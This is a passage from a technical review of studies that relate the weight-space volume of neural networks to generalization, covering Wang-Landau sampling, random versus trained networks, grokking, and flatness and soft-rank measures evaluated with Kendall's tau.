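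Pakman and colleagues apply the method to networks whose weights are all +1 or −1. The walk begins at some setting w, with log g = 0 for every bin and an update size of log f = 1. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights to get a new setting w′, and measure its accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Move to w′ with probability min(1, g(A, Q) / g(A′, Q′)), using the current estimates of g. Otherwise stay at w.
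3. Add log f to log g for the bin the walk is now in, and add 1 to that bin's count of visits. Do this even if the walk stayed where it was.
4. From time to time, check whether the counts are flat, for example whether the least visited bin has more than 80% of the average number of visits. If so, reset the counts to zero and halve log f.
5. Stop when log f is very small. Pakman and colleagues stop at 2^−17, or about 0.000008.

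Suppose there are only two bins, one with 1,000 times as many settings as the other. A walk that accepted every move would spend 99.9% of its time in the large bin. Under the Wang-Landau rule, each step there raises the large bin's estimate, which makes the walk less likely to return once it has left. The two estimates stop drifting apart when they differ by ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At that point the walk accepts only one in 1,000 proposals to enter the large bin, which cancels out the bin's 1,000-fold advantage in proposals.

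Every step changes one of the estimates by log f, so they never settle completely, and log f has to shrink. A single step changes an estimated volume by a factor of 2.7 when log f is 1, but by a negligible amount when log f is 2^−17.

Flat counts are not a good indicator that the estimate has converged, according to *Optimal Modification Factor and Convergence of the Wang-Landau Algorithm* (2008). *Fast Algorithm to Calculate Density of States* describes a related problem, in which the error stops falling because the halving rule is an unsuitable way to reduce log f. Some of the neural network studies instead reduce log f roughly in inverse proportion to the running time.

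### Why only differences in log volume have meaning

The acceptance rule uses only the ratio of two estimates. Multiplying every g by the same number would leave each step of the walk unchanged, so the walk can't determine that number. *On properties of the Wang–Landau algorithm* (2018) describes the result as a relative density of states. The method gives the difference in log g between any two bins, but not the value of log g in either.

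Mele and colleagues sampled binary networks at every level of training error, from no mistakes to all mistakes. They then scaled the volumes to add up to 2^N, the number of possible settings of N binary weights, which gave them absolute volumes. Pakman and colleagues could not do this because they had to restrict their walks to a small part of the range, so their curves can't show whether one architecture has a larger volume of well-fitting weights than another.

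Mele and colleagues measured only training error, so their results don't bear directly on generalization, but they do show how the fitting volume depends on the data. When the inputs were random, the density formed a bell curve centred on 50% error. For the MNIST digits 0 and 1, it fell almost linearly on either side of the centre. With two well-separated clouds of artificial points on opposite sides of the origin, most weight settings labelled either nearly all the points correctly or nearly all of them wrongly. Mislabelling some of the points moved these peaks toward the middle. Labels that follow the structure of the data therefore leave far more volume at zero training error than labels that don't.

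### Larger networks and continuous weights

A single walk can take a very long time to cover a wide range of accuracies. Replica exchange speeds this up by dividing the range into overlapping windows and running a separate walk in each. For one network, Pakman and colleagues covered test accuracies from 62% to 72% with four windows, each about four points wide and sharing about two points with the next. Now and then, two neighbouring walks that are both in the overlap propose to swap their weight settings w₁ and w₂. They do so with probability

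min(1, [g₁(w₁) g₂(w₂)] / [g₁(w₂) g₂(w₁)])

where g₁(w) is the first walk's current estimate for the bin containing w, and g₂(w) is the second's. A swap can free a walk that is stuck in one corner of its window by giving it a setting that arrived by a different route. *Monte Carlo methods for massively parallel computers* (2017) describes a version with several walks in each window, which average their estimates before they reduce log f.

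Each walk's log g has its own unknown additive constant, so Pakman and colleagues shifted the curves up or down until they matched as closely as possible where they overlapped, then averaged them there. Shifting the curves is valid because only the differences within each curve matter.

Flipping weights at random makes poor use of a network with continuous weights, where a gradient is available. The molecular-dynamics version treats the weights as the coordinates of moving particles. If S is the current estimate of log volume, the weights accelerate according to

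d²w/dt² = −∇S = −(∂S/∂ln L) ∇ln L − (∂S/∂Q) ∇Q

where L is the training loss. Friction and random kicks keep the particles' average energy constant. The kicks tend to carry the network toward combinations of loss and accuracy with a large volume, simply because most directions lead there, while the force pushes it toward combinations with a small volume. When the estimate is right, the two effects cancel and the network spends equal time everywhere, as in the original method. The estimate grows in the same way too, except that each update raises S by a narrow bell curve around the current point instead of raising a single bin.

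The gradient ∇Q requires a smooth version of test accuracy. For each test example, the method subtracts the highest wrong class's score from the correct class's score, multiplies the difference by a constant and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. With a constant of 7, a correctly classified example counts as 0.67 correct if the score difference is 0.1, and as 0.999 correct if it is 1. The smoothed accuracy is therefore close to the true accuracy only if the two scores are reasonably far apart.

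### Random networks that outperform trained ones

Ge Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used the original method on a small artificial task. The data were points in a plane, scattered slightly around the two arms of a spiral, and the network had to tell which arm each point belonged to. The training set had 20 points per arm, and the networks had three or four hidden layers of six or eight ReLU neurons.

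To keep the volumes finite, Zhang restricted every weight to between −2/√W and 2/√W, where W is the number of neurons in a layer, and measured volume uniformly inside this box. For eight neurons, the limits are about ±0.71. Zhang then calculated the average test accuracy of a random network at each level of training loss:

average Q at loss L = Σ_Q Q g(L, Q) / Σ_Q g(L, Q)

The unknown constant in g appears in both sums and cancels. To compare these averages with ordinary training, Zhang trained 100 networks in each condition with Adam and recorded the training loss they reached. The table shows the trained networks' test accuracy and then the test accuracy of random networks at the same loss.

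| Hidden layers × neurons | Weights | Trained / random, 2,000 passes | Trained / random, 5,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 6 | 116 | 71% / 83% | 74% / 85% |
| 3 × 8 | 186 | 73% / 85% | 77% / 87% |
| 4 × 6 | 158 | 73% / 84% | 75% / 85% |
| 4 × 8 | 258 | 74% / 86% | 78% / 87% |

Random networks were ahead in all eight comparisons, by 9 to 12 percentage points. This is stronger than the volume hypothesis requires, because gradient descent did worse than sampling by volume. But Zhang used a single learning rate, and the trained networks were still improving. Between 2,000 and 5,000 passes they gained 2 to 4 points, while the random networks at the matching loss gained 1 or 2, so the lead shrank for every architecture.

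Zhang also looked at networks with 100% training accuracy, whatever their loss. Among these networks, typical test accuracy rose with depth and fell with width. Zhang found the effect of width counter-intuitive, but both effects match what Alexander and colleagues later proved for matrix factorization.

Yang, Ge Zhang and colleagues used molecular dynamics to extend the comparison to four machine-learning tasks. They kept the limits of ±2/√W and reflected any weight that reached a limit back into the allowed range. They also tuned SGD's settings, which answers one objection to the spiral study. On MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of 362 weights, the most common test accuracy among weight settings with low training loss was 76%, compared with 68% for SGD. Another task was to tell deer from frogs in CIFAR-10 with a ResNet. Yang and colleagues call the general pattern the "high-entropy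 advantage", and Pakman and colleagues summarize it as typical test performance similar to or better than that of highly optimized SGD.

A network with 362 weights is tiny for MNIST, with less than one weight for each of an image's 784 pixels. When Yang and colleagues increased the width of one of their networks to 1,000, random sampling no longer had an advantage over Adam. The published version of their paper (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026) describes the effect as more pronounced in narrower networks. Most networks in practical use are much wider than the ones for which random sampling had a clear advantage.

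The loss of the advantage removes the evidence that gradient descent is worse than random sampling, but it doesn't refute the volume hypothesis. If random and trained networks reach the same accuracy, most of the low-loss volume still generalizes as well as the trained networks do.

### Grokking and the total volume

Members of the same group then studied grokking, or delayed generalization. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with hundreds of thousands of weights to compute x + y, x² + y, and x³ + xy² + y modulo 67. Each task has 67 × 67 = 4,489 possible questions, and they used half for training. With AdamW, the network learned the first two tasks after a delay and never learned the third.

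They mapped log volume against log training loss and smoothed test accuracy, with separate weight limits for each layer that covered the range weights normally reach in training. For the first two tasks, most of the volume at low training loss belonged to networks that generalize well. At the same loss, networks trained with AdamW had far lower test accuracy during the memorization phase, and they reached the high-volume region only after long training. For the third task, the largest volume at low loss belonged to networks that did not generalize. A few atypical settings reached a test accuracy of about 20%, compared with 1.5% for guessing.

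An earlier theory described grokking as a first-order phase transition, like water freezing. This would require a barrier between memorizing and generalizing networks, a range of intermediate accuracies with less volume than either end. Zhang, Shang and colleagues found no such barrier. They compare the memorizing network to glass, which forms when a liquid cools too fast for its molecules to arrange themselves and then changes very slowly toward a more stable state. They attribute the delay to the optimizer, which moves slowly because gradients are small once the training loss is low. They acknowledge that the earlier theory used different networks and data, so it may still be right about those.

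Fan and colleagues measured the volume around a single network and found that it shrank during grokking, whereas Zhang, Shang and colleagues measured the total volume of all networks with a given loss and accuracy. Their results seem to conflict, but many small neighbourhoods can add up to a large total.

In a further experiment, Zhang, Shang and colleagues fixed the weight norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights) at 30, a known way to prevent grokking. The test accuracy of AdamW's networks then stayed very close to that of the typical random network throughout training, though still slightly below it. This held for transformers of three widths, and width had no clear effect. Most of the random networks' large advantage in the grokking experiments therefore came from letting the trained networks' weights grow to sizes at which AdamW memorizes first.

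However, small weights weren't necessary for generalization. Zhang, Shang and colleagues also built an optimizer, WanD, that runs a simplified version of the sampler on training loss alone. A network trained with WanD learned modular addition in about 2,000 steps with hardly any delay, while the size of its weights grew to about 175. WanD has been useful only as a demonstration so far, because it is sensitive to its settings and becomes unstable near the point of generalization.

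These maps take a lot of compute. The one for modular addition took 60 million updates at about 100 GPU-hours per million, or roughly 6,000 GPU-hours in total, though the network itself trains in minutes.

### Binary networks trained on up to 600 images

Peleg and Hein had found that gradient descent beats random sampling on very small training sets, while Yang and colleagues had found that random networks do as well or better. Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference, so they ran replica exchange on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, balanced across ten classes.

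Their Base network has one convolutional layer, a hidden layer of 64 neurons and 75,958 weights. The Deeper network adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights. The Wider network has 128 hidden neurons and 151,862 weights. The walks flipped three to nine weights at a time and stayed among networks with at most five training errors.

For comparison, they trained the same networks with BinaryConnect, which updates continuous weights by gradient descent but uses only their signs in the network. The table gives the most common test accuracy among random networks that fit every training image, followed by the average test accuracy for gradient descent on the full training set.

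| Data and network | Random / trained, 30 images | Random / trained, 300 images | Random / trained, 600 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Base | 28.5% / 58.7% | 66.6% / 83.2% | 75.0% / 88.5% |
| MNIST, Deeper | 29.5% / 55.2% | 70.5% / 78.8% | 72.9% / 85.5% |
| MNIST, Wider | 30.9% / 59.5% | 68.7% / 84.1% | 77.1% / 89.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Base | 31.7% / 58.8% | 62.1% / 76.5% | 67.3% / 76.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, Deeper | 32.4% / 53.6% | 61.5% / 72.8% | 65.6% / 71.0% |
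| Fashion-MNIST, Wider | 33.4% / 61.2% | 62.0% / 77.5% | 68.1% / 79.6% |

Gradient descent leads by 21 to 30 points with 30 images and by 5 to 14 with 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient learning's advantage generally shrinks as the training set grows. They argue that the optimizer's bias is essential in small datasets, while in larger ones the architecture increasingly determines how well a network that fits the data generalizes.

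There are twelve series of results, counting both SGD with small batches and full-batch gradient descent. The lead shrank in all twelve between 30 and 300 images, but between 300 and 600 it shrank in eight and grew in four. The largest increase was for the Deeper network on MNIST, where the lead of full-batch gradient descent rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points. That network's trained accuracy varied by 4 to 6 points between runs, so the increase may be noise.

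A difference in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods improve, so the ratio of their errors is a useful check. By this measure, gradient descent's advantage on MNIST grew with more data. The typical random Base network made 1.7 times as many errors as the trained one with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose for the other two architectures.

On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell for all three architectures, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the Base network, for example. Part of that decline comes from the trained networks. Doubling the data from 300 to 600 images left the trained Base network's accuracy unchanged and lowered the Deeper network's by almost 2 points, which suggests a problem with training. The learning rate was never changed, and with a better-tuned optimizer the trained networks might have kept more of their lead over the random ones. In every row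 of the table, random networks with 600 images are still less accurate than trained networks with 300.

Pakman and colleagues' other main finding is that, as the training set grows, test accuracy varies less among random networks that fit it. The peak in log g narrowed for every architecture and both datasets. The architecture and data together therefore determine the test accuracy of a randomly sampled fitting network more precisely. Pakman and colleagues relate this to Fan and colleagues' shrinking volumes, but their own curves give log g only up to an additive constant, so a narrower peak doesn't show whether the total volume shrank.

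Narrowing can also make the trained networks less typical, even as their lead shrinks. If g near its peak is shaped like a bell curve with standard deviation s, the density d points above the peak is lower than at the peak by a factor of exp(d²/(2s²)). That factor is about 10^49 both for a lead of 30 points with a standard deviation of 2 and for a lead of 15 points with a standard deviation of 1. The trained networks become easier to find by random sampling only if their lead shrinks by a larger factor than the peak's width. The published curves don't show whether this happens, because each covers only 10 points of test accuracy and the trained network usually falls outside that range.

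Using this method on many more than 600 images would be difficult. The longest run, for the Wider network on 600 MNIST images, took 645 hours, and each of its walks made almost 970 million steps. The shortest of the 300-image runs took 274 hours. Every step requires classifying the whole training set and all 10,000 test images. Pakman and colleagues illustrate the reliability of the estimates with four independent runs, but these used 30 images, where the sampling is easiest.

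### Does dataset size explain the disagreement?

Pakman and colleagues classify Yang and colleagues' experiments as using large training sets. That description doesn't fit the MNIST experiment, which used fewer images than Pakman and colleagues' own middle condition, and it fits the spiral study even less.

| Experiment | Training examples | Weights | Random minus trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
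| Zhang, spiral, 4 × 8 network, 5,000 passes | 40 | 258 | +9 points |
| Yang and colleagues, MNIST | 250 | 362 | +8 points |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST, Base | 300 | 75,958 | −16.6 points |
| Pakman and colleagues, MNIST, Base | 600 | 75,958 | −13.5 points |

The lead changes by about 25 points between the second and third rows, while the number of images hardly changes. Dataset size may well affect the size of the lead within one experimental design, but it can't explain why the lead changes sign between designs.

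The number of examples per weight differs much more, from 0.004 in the Base network with 300 images to about 0.7 in Yang and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a factor of 175. A network with barely more weights than examples has few ways to fit the data, and gradient descent may struggle to find the good ones. The advantage disappears at width 1,000, which is consistent with this explanation, but two other results are not. Doubling the number of weights from Base to Wider reduced gradient descent's lead on MNIST at all three dataset sizes but increased it on Fashion-MNIST at all three. The grokking transformers had about 0.01 examples per weight, close to the figure for Pakman and colleagues' networks with 600 images, yet typical random networks were far ahead of AdamW for much of training.

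Binary weights are another possible cause, and Pakman and colleagues note that their networks differ from ordinary ones in having them. Physicists have studied binary weights in the perceptron, a network with no hidden layer. *Typical and atypical solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2023) describes typical solutions with binary weights as isolated, so even a small change to the weights produces training errors. Practical algorithms instead find solutions in rare, dense clusters. *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance* (2015) reports that these solutions also generalize better than typical ones. If the same happens in deeper networks, restricting the weights to two values would itself give training an advantage over random sampling. Binary weights can't be the whole explanation, though, because Peleg and Hein found an effect in the same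 direction with continuous weights.

The limits on the weights matter because the studies define a good fit differently. Pakman and colleagues count every network that labels the training images correctly, however narrowly. Yang and colleagues consider networks with low training loss whose weights lie inside a box. The box limits how far scaling up the weights can lower the loss, so a low loss there usually means that the class boundaries stay well away from the training points. Random networks that meet this stricter condition should generalize better than those that only label the training data correctly. The grokking experiment with fixed-size weights shows that generalization in trained networks can depend just as strongly on weight scale.

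The remaining possible explanation is a poorly set up optimizer. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, a better choice of starting weights raised SGD's accuracy by almost 13 points, more than random networks' lead in either the spiral or the MNIST experiment. Yang and colleagues did tune SGD, so poor settings are less likely to explain their result than Zhang's, though a very narrow network can be hard to train well under any settings. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, weak tuning would instead make gradient descent's lead look too small. Small batches often did worse there than full-batch training, with 81.7% against 88.5% for the Base network on 600 MNIST images, so a well-tuned optimizer's lead could be larger than the table suggests.

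None of these studies changed one factor at a time. The most useful next experiment would be to give Yang and colleagues' 362-weight network binary weights, or Pakman and colleagues' Base network continuous ones, while keeping the images, the definition of a good fit and the optimizer the same. If random sampling lost its lead in the small network, binary weights would be the likely cause. If it kept its lead there and still trailed in the large network, the number of weights would be the better explanation.

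## Comparing volume with the gap across architectures and datasets, 2019 to 2026

Varying one factor at a time matters just as much for the practical question of whether volume can rank networks by their generalization gap. To test a proposed measure, researchers train many networks with different settings, compute the measure and the gap for each, and check whether the two put the networks in the same order. They often summarize the agreement with Kendall's tau, which considers every pair of networks:

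τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 if the two orders agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. When there are no ties, the measure orders a fraction (1 + τ)/2 of the pairs correctly, so a tau of 0.4 means that 70% of the pairs are ordered correctly. Tau depends only on order, so it is the same for a volume as for its logarithm.

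### When a good correlation misleads

Suppose a measure should be higher for networks with larger gaps, and someone tests it on four networks.

| Network | Training examples | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | 18 points |
| B | 1,000 | 9 | 20 points |
| C | 10,000 | 2 | 4 points |
| D | 10,000 | 1 | 6 points |

The Pearson correlation, which describes how closely the points follow a straight line, is 0.96. But A has a higher value and a smaller gap than B, as does C compared with D, so the measure ranks both pairs wrongly when the amount of data is held fixed. Its high correlation comes entirely from training set size, which is known without computing the measure. The same would happen if A and B were narrow networks and C and D were wide ones.

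Tau is only 0.33 for these four networks, but the problem can affect it too. With ten dataset sizes and two networks at each, arranged in the same way, tau would be 0.89 overall and still −1 within each size.

Pooling results can also make a useful measure look bad. In Fan and colleagues' MNIST experiments, larger volumes correlated with better accuracy when only the batch size varied, but with worse accuracy when the amount of data varied. A single tau for all those networks would depend mostly on how many came from each experiment.

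### The large comparisons

In 2019, Jiang and colleagues evaluated more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks. They used a "granulated" tau to limit the pooling problem. It compares networks that differ in only one setting, then averages over the settings. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that two measures combining sharpness with weight size scored 0.360 and 0.398, which means they ordered roughly 70% of the compared pairs correctly. Leaving out weight size made little difference.

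*Entropic Gradient Descent Algorithms and Wide Flat Minima* (Pittorino, Lucibello and colleagues, 2021) describes the same study more positively, emphasizing that one flatness measure, the average rise in training error after adding noise to the weights, was among its best and most consistent predictors. The two descriptions concern different measures, and even the best measure in such a comparison can rank many pairs of networks wrongly.

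Averaging over settings can hide a setting in which a measure always fails. A measure with a tau of 0.56 in nine settings and −1 in a tenth still has an average of 0.4. Dziugaite and colleagues published another large comparison in 2020. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, conclude from the two studies that no single measure explains generalization under every change of settings. Shoham and colleagues report that Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) found cases in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was negatively correlated with the gap, meaning that sharper networks tended to have smaller gaps.

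Most measures in this literature are proxies that are easier to compute than volume and might be expected to rise or fall with it.

| Measure | What it calculates | Volume or stand-in? |
|---|---|---|
| Local entropy | Share of a ball around the network where the training error is no higher | Volume |
| Log-determinant of the Hessian | Product of the widths of a bell-shaped region | Volume, if the bell shape is accurate |
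| P(S) bound | Fitting volume, usually from a Gaussian process | Volume |
| Local energy | Average rise in training error under noise | Stand-in |
| Trace, largest eigenvalue | Total curvature, greatest curvature | Stand-in |
| Soft rank | Roughly, the number of directions that the data constrain | Stand-in |
| Weight norm, path norm | Size of the weights or of their products | Stand-in |

### Local entropy

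Local entropy comes from the 2015 work on dense clusters of solutions in networks with binary weights. For continuous weights, Pittorino and colleagues define it at a trained network w₀ and a radius r as

Φ(w₀, r) = (1/N) ln (V_fit / V_ball)

V_ball is the volume of the ball of radius r around w₀, and V_fit is the volume of the part of it where the training error is no higher than at w₀. Local entropy is never above zero. As r grows, it stays near zero in a flat region and drops quickly in a sharp one. Because it is divided by N, a value near zero can still mean that V_fit is a tiny fraction of V_ball. In a network with a million weights, a local entropy of −0.01 means that V_fit is only about 10^−4,343 of V_ball. Unlike the local volume V(w₀), local entropy also counts low-error settings when the straight line to them from w₀ crosses a region of high loss.

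Chaudhari and colleagues turned a smooth version of this quantity into a training method, Entropy-SGD, in 2016. The method tries to increase

F(w₀) = ln ∫ exp( −βL(w) − (βγ/2)|w − w₀|² ) dw

where β sets how heavily loss counts and γ sets how close to w₀ the settings must be. Apart from a constant, the integral is the gradual version of the fitting volume, with β in place of m and a bell-curve prior centred on the trained network instead of on zero. Its gradient has a simple form:

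∇F(w₀) = βγ (⟨w⟩ − w₀)

⟨w⟩ is the average of the nearby settings, with low-loss settings counting most, so each step moves the network toward the middle of the low-loss settings around it. Entropy-SGD estimates ⟨w⟩ with a few steps of SGLD, the noisy version of SGD that researchers also use to estimate the local learning coefficient.

Pittorino and colleagues could compute local entropy itself only for a shallow network. It had 784 inputs and nine hidden neurons, and learned to tell dresses from coats in 500 black-and-white Fashion-MNIST images. They trained it with five procedures, including two speeds of SGD, with 50 restarts each. The procedures ranked in the same order by local entropy, local energy and test error. In a separate test without entropy-based training, they varied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Networks trained with more dropout had higher local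 entropy and lower test error.

No one knows how to do this calculation for deep networks in general, so they measured local energy instead. They added random noise to each weight, with a standard deviation of half the weight's size, and recorded the rise in training error. Across about a dozen CIFAR-10 networks that shared an architecture but differed in dropout, batch size and weight decay, this rise had a correlation of 0.90 with test error. That is strong evidence that local energy predicts test error within one architecture, but only indirect evidence that volume does. Local energy measures the average rise in training error around a solution, while local entropy measures how much of the surrounding region has low error, so a region with a few very steep directions can have high local energy and still have a large volume.

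Pittorino and colleagues also note that the correlation disappears if the networks have different training errors, and that neither measure can be compared between architectures, whose loss landscapes may be very different.

Their experiments with training methods are closer to an intervention. With the same number of passes through the data, Entropy-SGD lowered the test error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 13.1% to 12.1%, and that of ResNet-50 on Tiny ImageNet from 45.2% to 41.7%. A related method trains three copies of the network and gradually pulls them together. It gave similar gains on these two tasks but none for two stronger networks, whose errors went from 2.1% to 2.2% and from 20.5% to 20.6%.

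A quantity can be worth optimizing without being a good predictor. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which often improves test performance even though rescaling can change the size of the weights without changing the function. Flatness showed the same pattern in the 2021 comparison with log P(f), where it no longer correlated with accuracy for a fully connected network trained with Entropy-SGD.

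### Counting the directions that the data constrain

Shoham and colleagues think flatness can predict the gap if researchers measure it differently. Their measure is the soft rank of the Hessian:

soft rank = Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + ρ)

The hᵢ are the eigenvalues, or curvatures, and ρ is the strength of weight decay. A direction with curvature far above ρ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with curvature far below ρ adds almost nothing. The soft rank is therefore roughly the number of directions in which the data, rather than weight decay, determine the weights.

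They compare it with the log-determinant, which is the volume term in MacKay's Laplace approximation:

½ Σᵢ ln(1 + hᵢ/ρ)

This is the negative log of the low-loss region's volume, with each width measured relative to the width of the prior that weight decay implies.

Suppose a network has three weights, with ρ = 0.01. The first row of the table gives its original curvatures, and each of the other two rows changes one of them.

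| Curvatures | Largest | Trace | Soft rank | Log-determinant term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 1, 0.0001 | 100 | 101 | 2.0 | 6.9 |
| 1,000, 1, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,001 | 2.0 | 8.1 |
| 100, 1, 1 | 100 | 102 | 3.0 | 9.2 |

Making a steep direction ten times as steep greatly increases the largest eigenvalue and the trace but barely changes the soft rank, because the data already constrained that direction. Constraining a free direction barely changes the largest eigenvalue and the trace but raises the soft rank by one. Both changes affect the log-determinant, but the second affects it more.

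If the loss is a quadratic bowl around the trained network, the sampling estimate of the local learning coefficient is exactly half the soft rank, with ρ replaced by γ/t, the strength of the pull toward the trained network.

### The calibration condition

The soft rank has a theoretical link to the gap in loss. For a large number of training examples m, and under the conditions below,

expected gap ≈ soft rank / m

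A soft rank of 200 and 10,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.02 nats. This approximation mainly requires the network to be calibrated, meaning its probabilities match the true frequencies. For example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% chance of being a cat must be cats. The network's errors and its confidence must also be uncorrelated with the first and second derivatives of its outputs. Weight decay must be weak for the approximation to be close.

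Without calibration, the estimate needs an extra factor:

expected gap ≈ α × soft rank / m,  with α = squared error / uncertainty

The squared error compares the predicted probabilities with the correct labels. The uncertainty is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities, averaged over inputs. For a calibrated network, α is 1.

Overconfidence can make α very large. Take a two-class network that always gives its answer a probability of 99% but is wrong on 10% of new inputs. Its average squared error is 0.196 and its uncertainty is 0.0198, so α is about 10, and the true gap is about ten times what the soft rank alone would predict. If the same network labels every training example correctly, α computed from the training data is about 0.01. Shoham and colleagues conclude that the soft rank can be estimated from training data but α cannot. In their experiments, the soft rank predicted the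 gap less well for networks that were more overfitted or less calibrated, which are often the networks for which people most want a prediction.

### Results on small networks

Shoham and colleagues tested the measures on a network with one hidden layer of 70 neurons, a network with two such layers, and a three-layer convolutional network. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 training examples, and varied the weight decay, learning rate and batch size. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher matrix, which is close to it near a minimum and has no negative eigenvalues. To make the full matrix practical to compute, they shrank every image to 7 × 7 greyscale pixels. Judging by the layer sizes, every network had fewer than 10,000 weights.

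| Measure, from training data only | Kendall's tau with the gap | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 | 92% |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 | 91% |
| Trace | 0.28 | 64% |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 | 54% |

Approximations to the matrix that take less compute lowered the tau of the first two measures to between 0.68 and 0.78, which is still far above the tau of the other measures.

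The log-determinant's tau of 0.82 is some of the best evidence that a volume can predict the gap across architectures and datasets. But each measure has only one tau, apparently computed over the whole collection, so the four-network problem applies. Dataset and training set size both affect the gap, so a measure could get a high tau just by varying with them.

A more specific concern is that the weight decay, ρ, appears in the formulas for the soft rank and log-determinant but not in those for the trace and largest eigenvalue. The experiments used seven values of ρ, the largest ten million times the smallest. With 5,000 examples, the largest value is 20, which probably keeps the weights so close to zero that the network learns almost nothing. Such a network has almost no gap, and dividing by such a large ρ also gives it a very low soft rank and log-determinant. Some of the pairs these two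 measures order correctly may therefore be ones that ρ alone would too. Reporting tau for ρ alone, and for each measure with ρ held fixed, would show how much the curvature adds. Holding ρ fixed would also avoid comparing volumes under different priors, since each value of ρ implies a prior of a different width.

### Measures that change while test error stays the same

Zhang and Louis argue that if a small change in training barely affects test error, a good generalization measure should barely change either. Most measures computed from trained weights fail this test.

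The main example is the path norm, which multiplies the weights along every route from input to output, adds up the squares of these products and takes the square root. Rescaling neighbouring layers of a ReLU network leaves the path norm unchanged, so it should be one of the more reliable measures. When ResNet-50 was trained with SGD on increasing amounts of Fashion-MNIST, the path norm started near 10^5 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and showed no consistent trend. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between 10^5 and 10^6 and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error was similar in all three cases.

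With SGD at a learning rate of 0.001, the path norm fell as the share of corrupted training labels increased, but at 0.1 it rose. After training accuracy reached 100%, the size of the weights and their distance from the starting point kept growing with Adam but levelled off with SGD.

Zhang and Louis measured this instability by comparing pairs of runs whose test errors were within one percentage point of each other. They used three architectures on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with seven learning rates, two optimizers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The table gives the typical ratio of the larger to the smaller value of each measure within a pair.

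| Measure | Typical ratio |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Flatness, from the amount of noise the network tolerates | 1.5 |
| PAC-Bayes measure combining that noise with the size of the weights | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from the starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of the layers' largest stretching factors | 10^28 |

The ratios aren't fully comparable, because squaring a measure squares its ratio without changing how it ranks networks, and the last measure multiplies together a factor for every layer. The number of weights has a perfect stability score because training can't change it, but it predicts the gap poorly, which illustrates Zhang and Louis's point that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

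The flatness row implies very large differences in volume. If one network tolerates 1.5 times as much noise as another in every direction, its region is 1.5^N times as large, or about 10^176,000 times for a million weights. Huang and colleagues' ratio of 10^10,000 between good and bad regions corresponds to a difference in radius of only about 9%. These are different networks, trained with a wider range of settings, so the comparison is rough. But an enormous ratio between two volumes is not by itself evidence that the networks generalize differently. Researchers also need to know how much the volume varies among networks that generalize equally well.

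### Does the measure follow the difficulty of the data?

The PAC-Bayes measure in the table above depends less on training settings than the path norm does, but for ResNet-50 it didn't reflect the differences in error between datasets. It had nearly the same value on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it fell at the same rate on all three as the training set grew. The actual error was lowest and fell fastest on MNIST, and was highest and fell slowest on CIFAR-10.

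Zhang and Louis found a similar problem with bounds computed by compressing a trained network and counting the bits needed to describe it. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, the complexity term hardly changed with the amount of training data. The bounds were tight largely because the compressed network made many training errors, and its training error rose toward its test error as the dataset grew. This is discouraging for the description-length argument, which relates that length to volume, although the result concerns one compression method and not volume itself.

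The bound based on P(S) did better. Zhang and Louis calculated it with a Gaussian process for two-class versions of the three datasets. As in the 2018 experiments, the bound was lowest for MNIST, higher for Fashion-MNIST and highest for CIFAR-10, and it rose with the share of wrong labels. It also reproduced the different rates at which the errors fell. Ordering three datasets correctly is modest evidence, since a random order would be right one time in six.

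A test with shuffled pixels is more informative. If the pixels of every MNIST image are rearranged in the same way, the task is equivalent for a fully connected network, because it treats all positions alike, but a convolutional network loses the benefit of having related pixels next to each other. If each image is shuffled differently, there is almost nothing left to learn.

| Network and images | Test error | P(S) bound |
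|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, original | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, same shuffle | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected, independent shuffles | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50, original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50, same shuffle | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50, independent shuffles | 44–46% | 50.4% |

The bound changes when, and only when, the task becomes harder for that architecture. It also ranks the two architectures correctly, both on the original images and after a shared shuffle.

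However, P(S) doesn't depend on how training went, so the bound is the same for every optimizer, learning rate, batch size and stopping time. Zhang and Louis regard this as both a strength and a limitation. A fitting volume can help explain why one dataset is harder than another, but it can't be used to determine which of two networks with the same architecture and training data has the smaller gap. That comparison requires a quantity measured on each individual network, and those are the quantities that proved unstable. Zhang and Louis also accept that the Gaussian-process estimate could fail where learned features matter more.

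### Sharpness and complexity together

Cheng and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had lost information by combining sharpness and complexity into a single number. They kept the two separate and tested 16 pairs of measures, pairing each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures. Each of the eight is either a proxy for volume or a measure of size.

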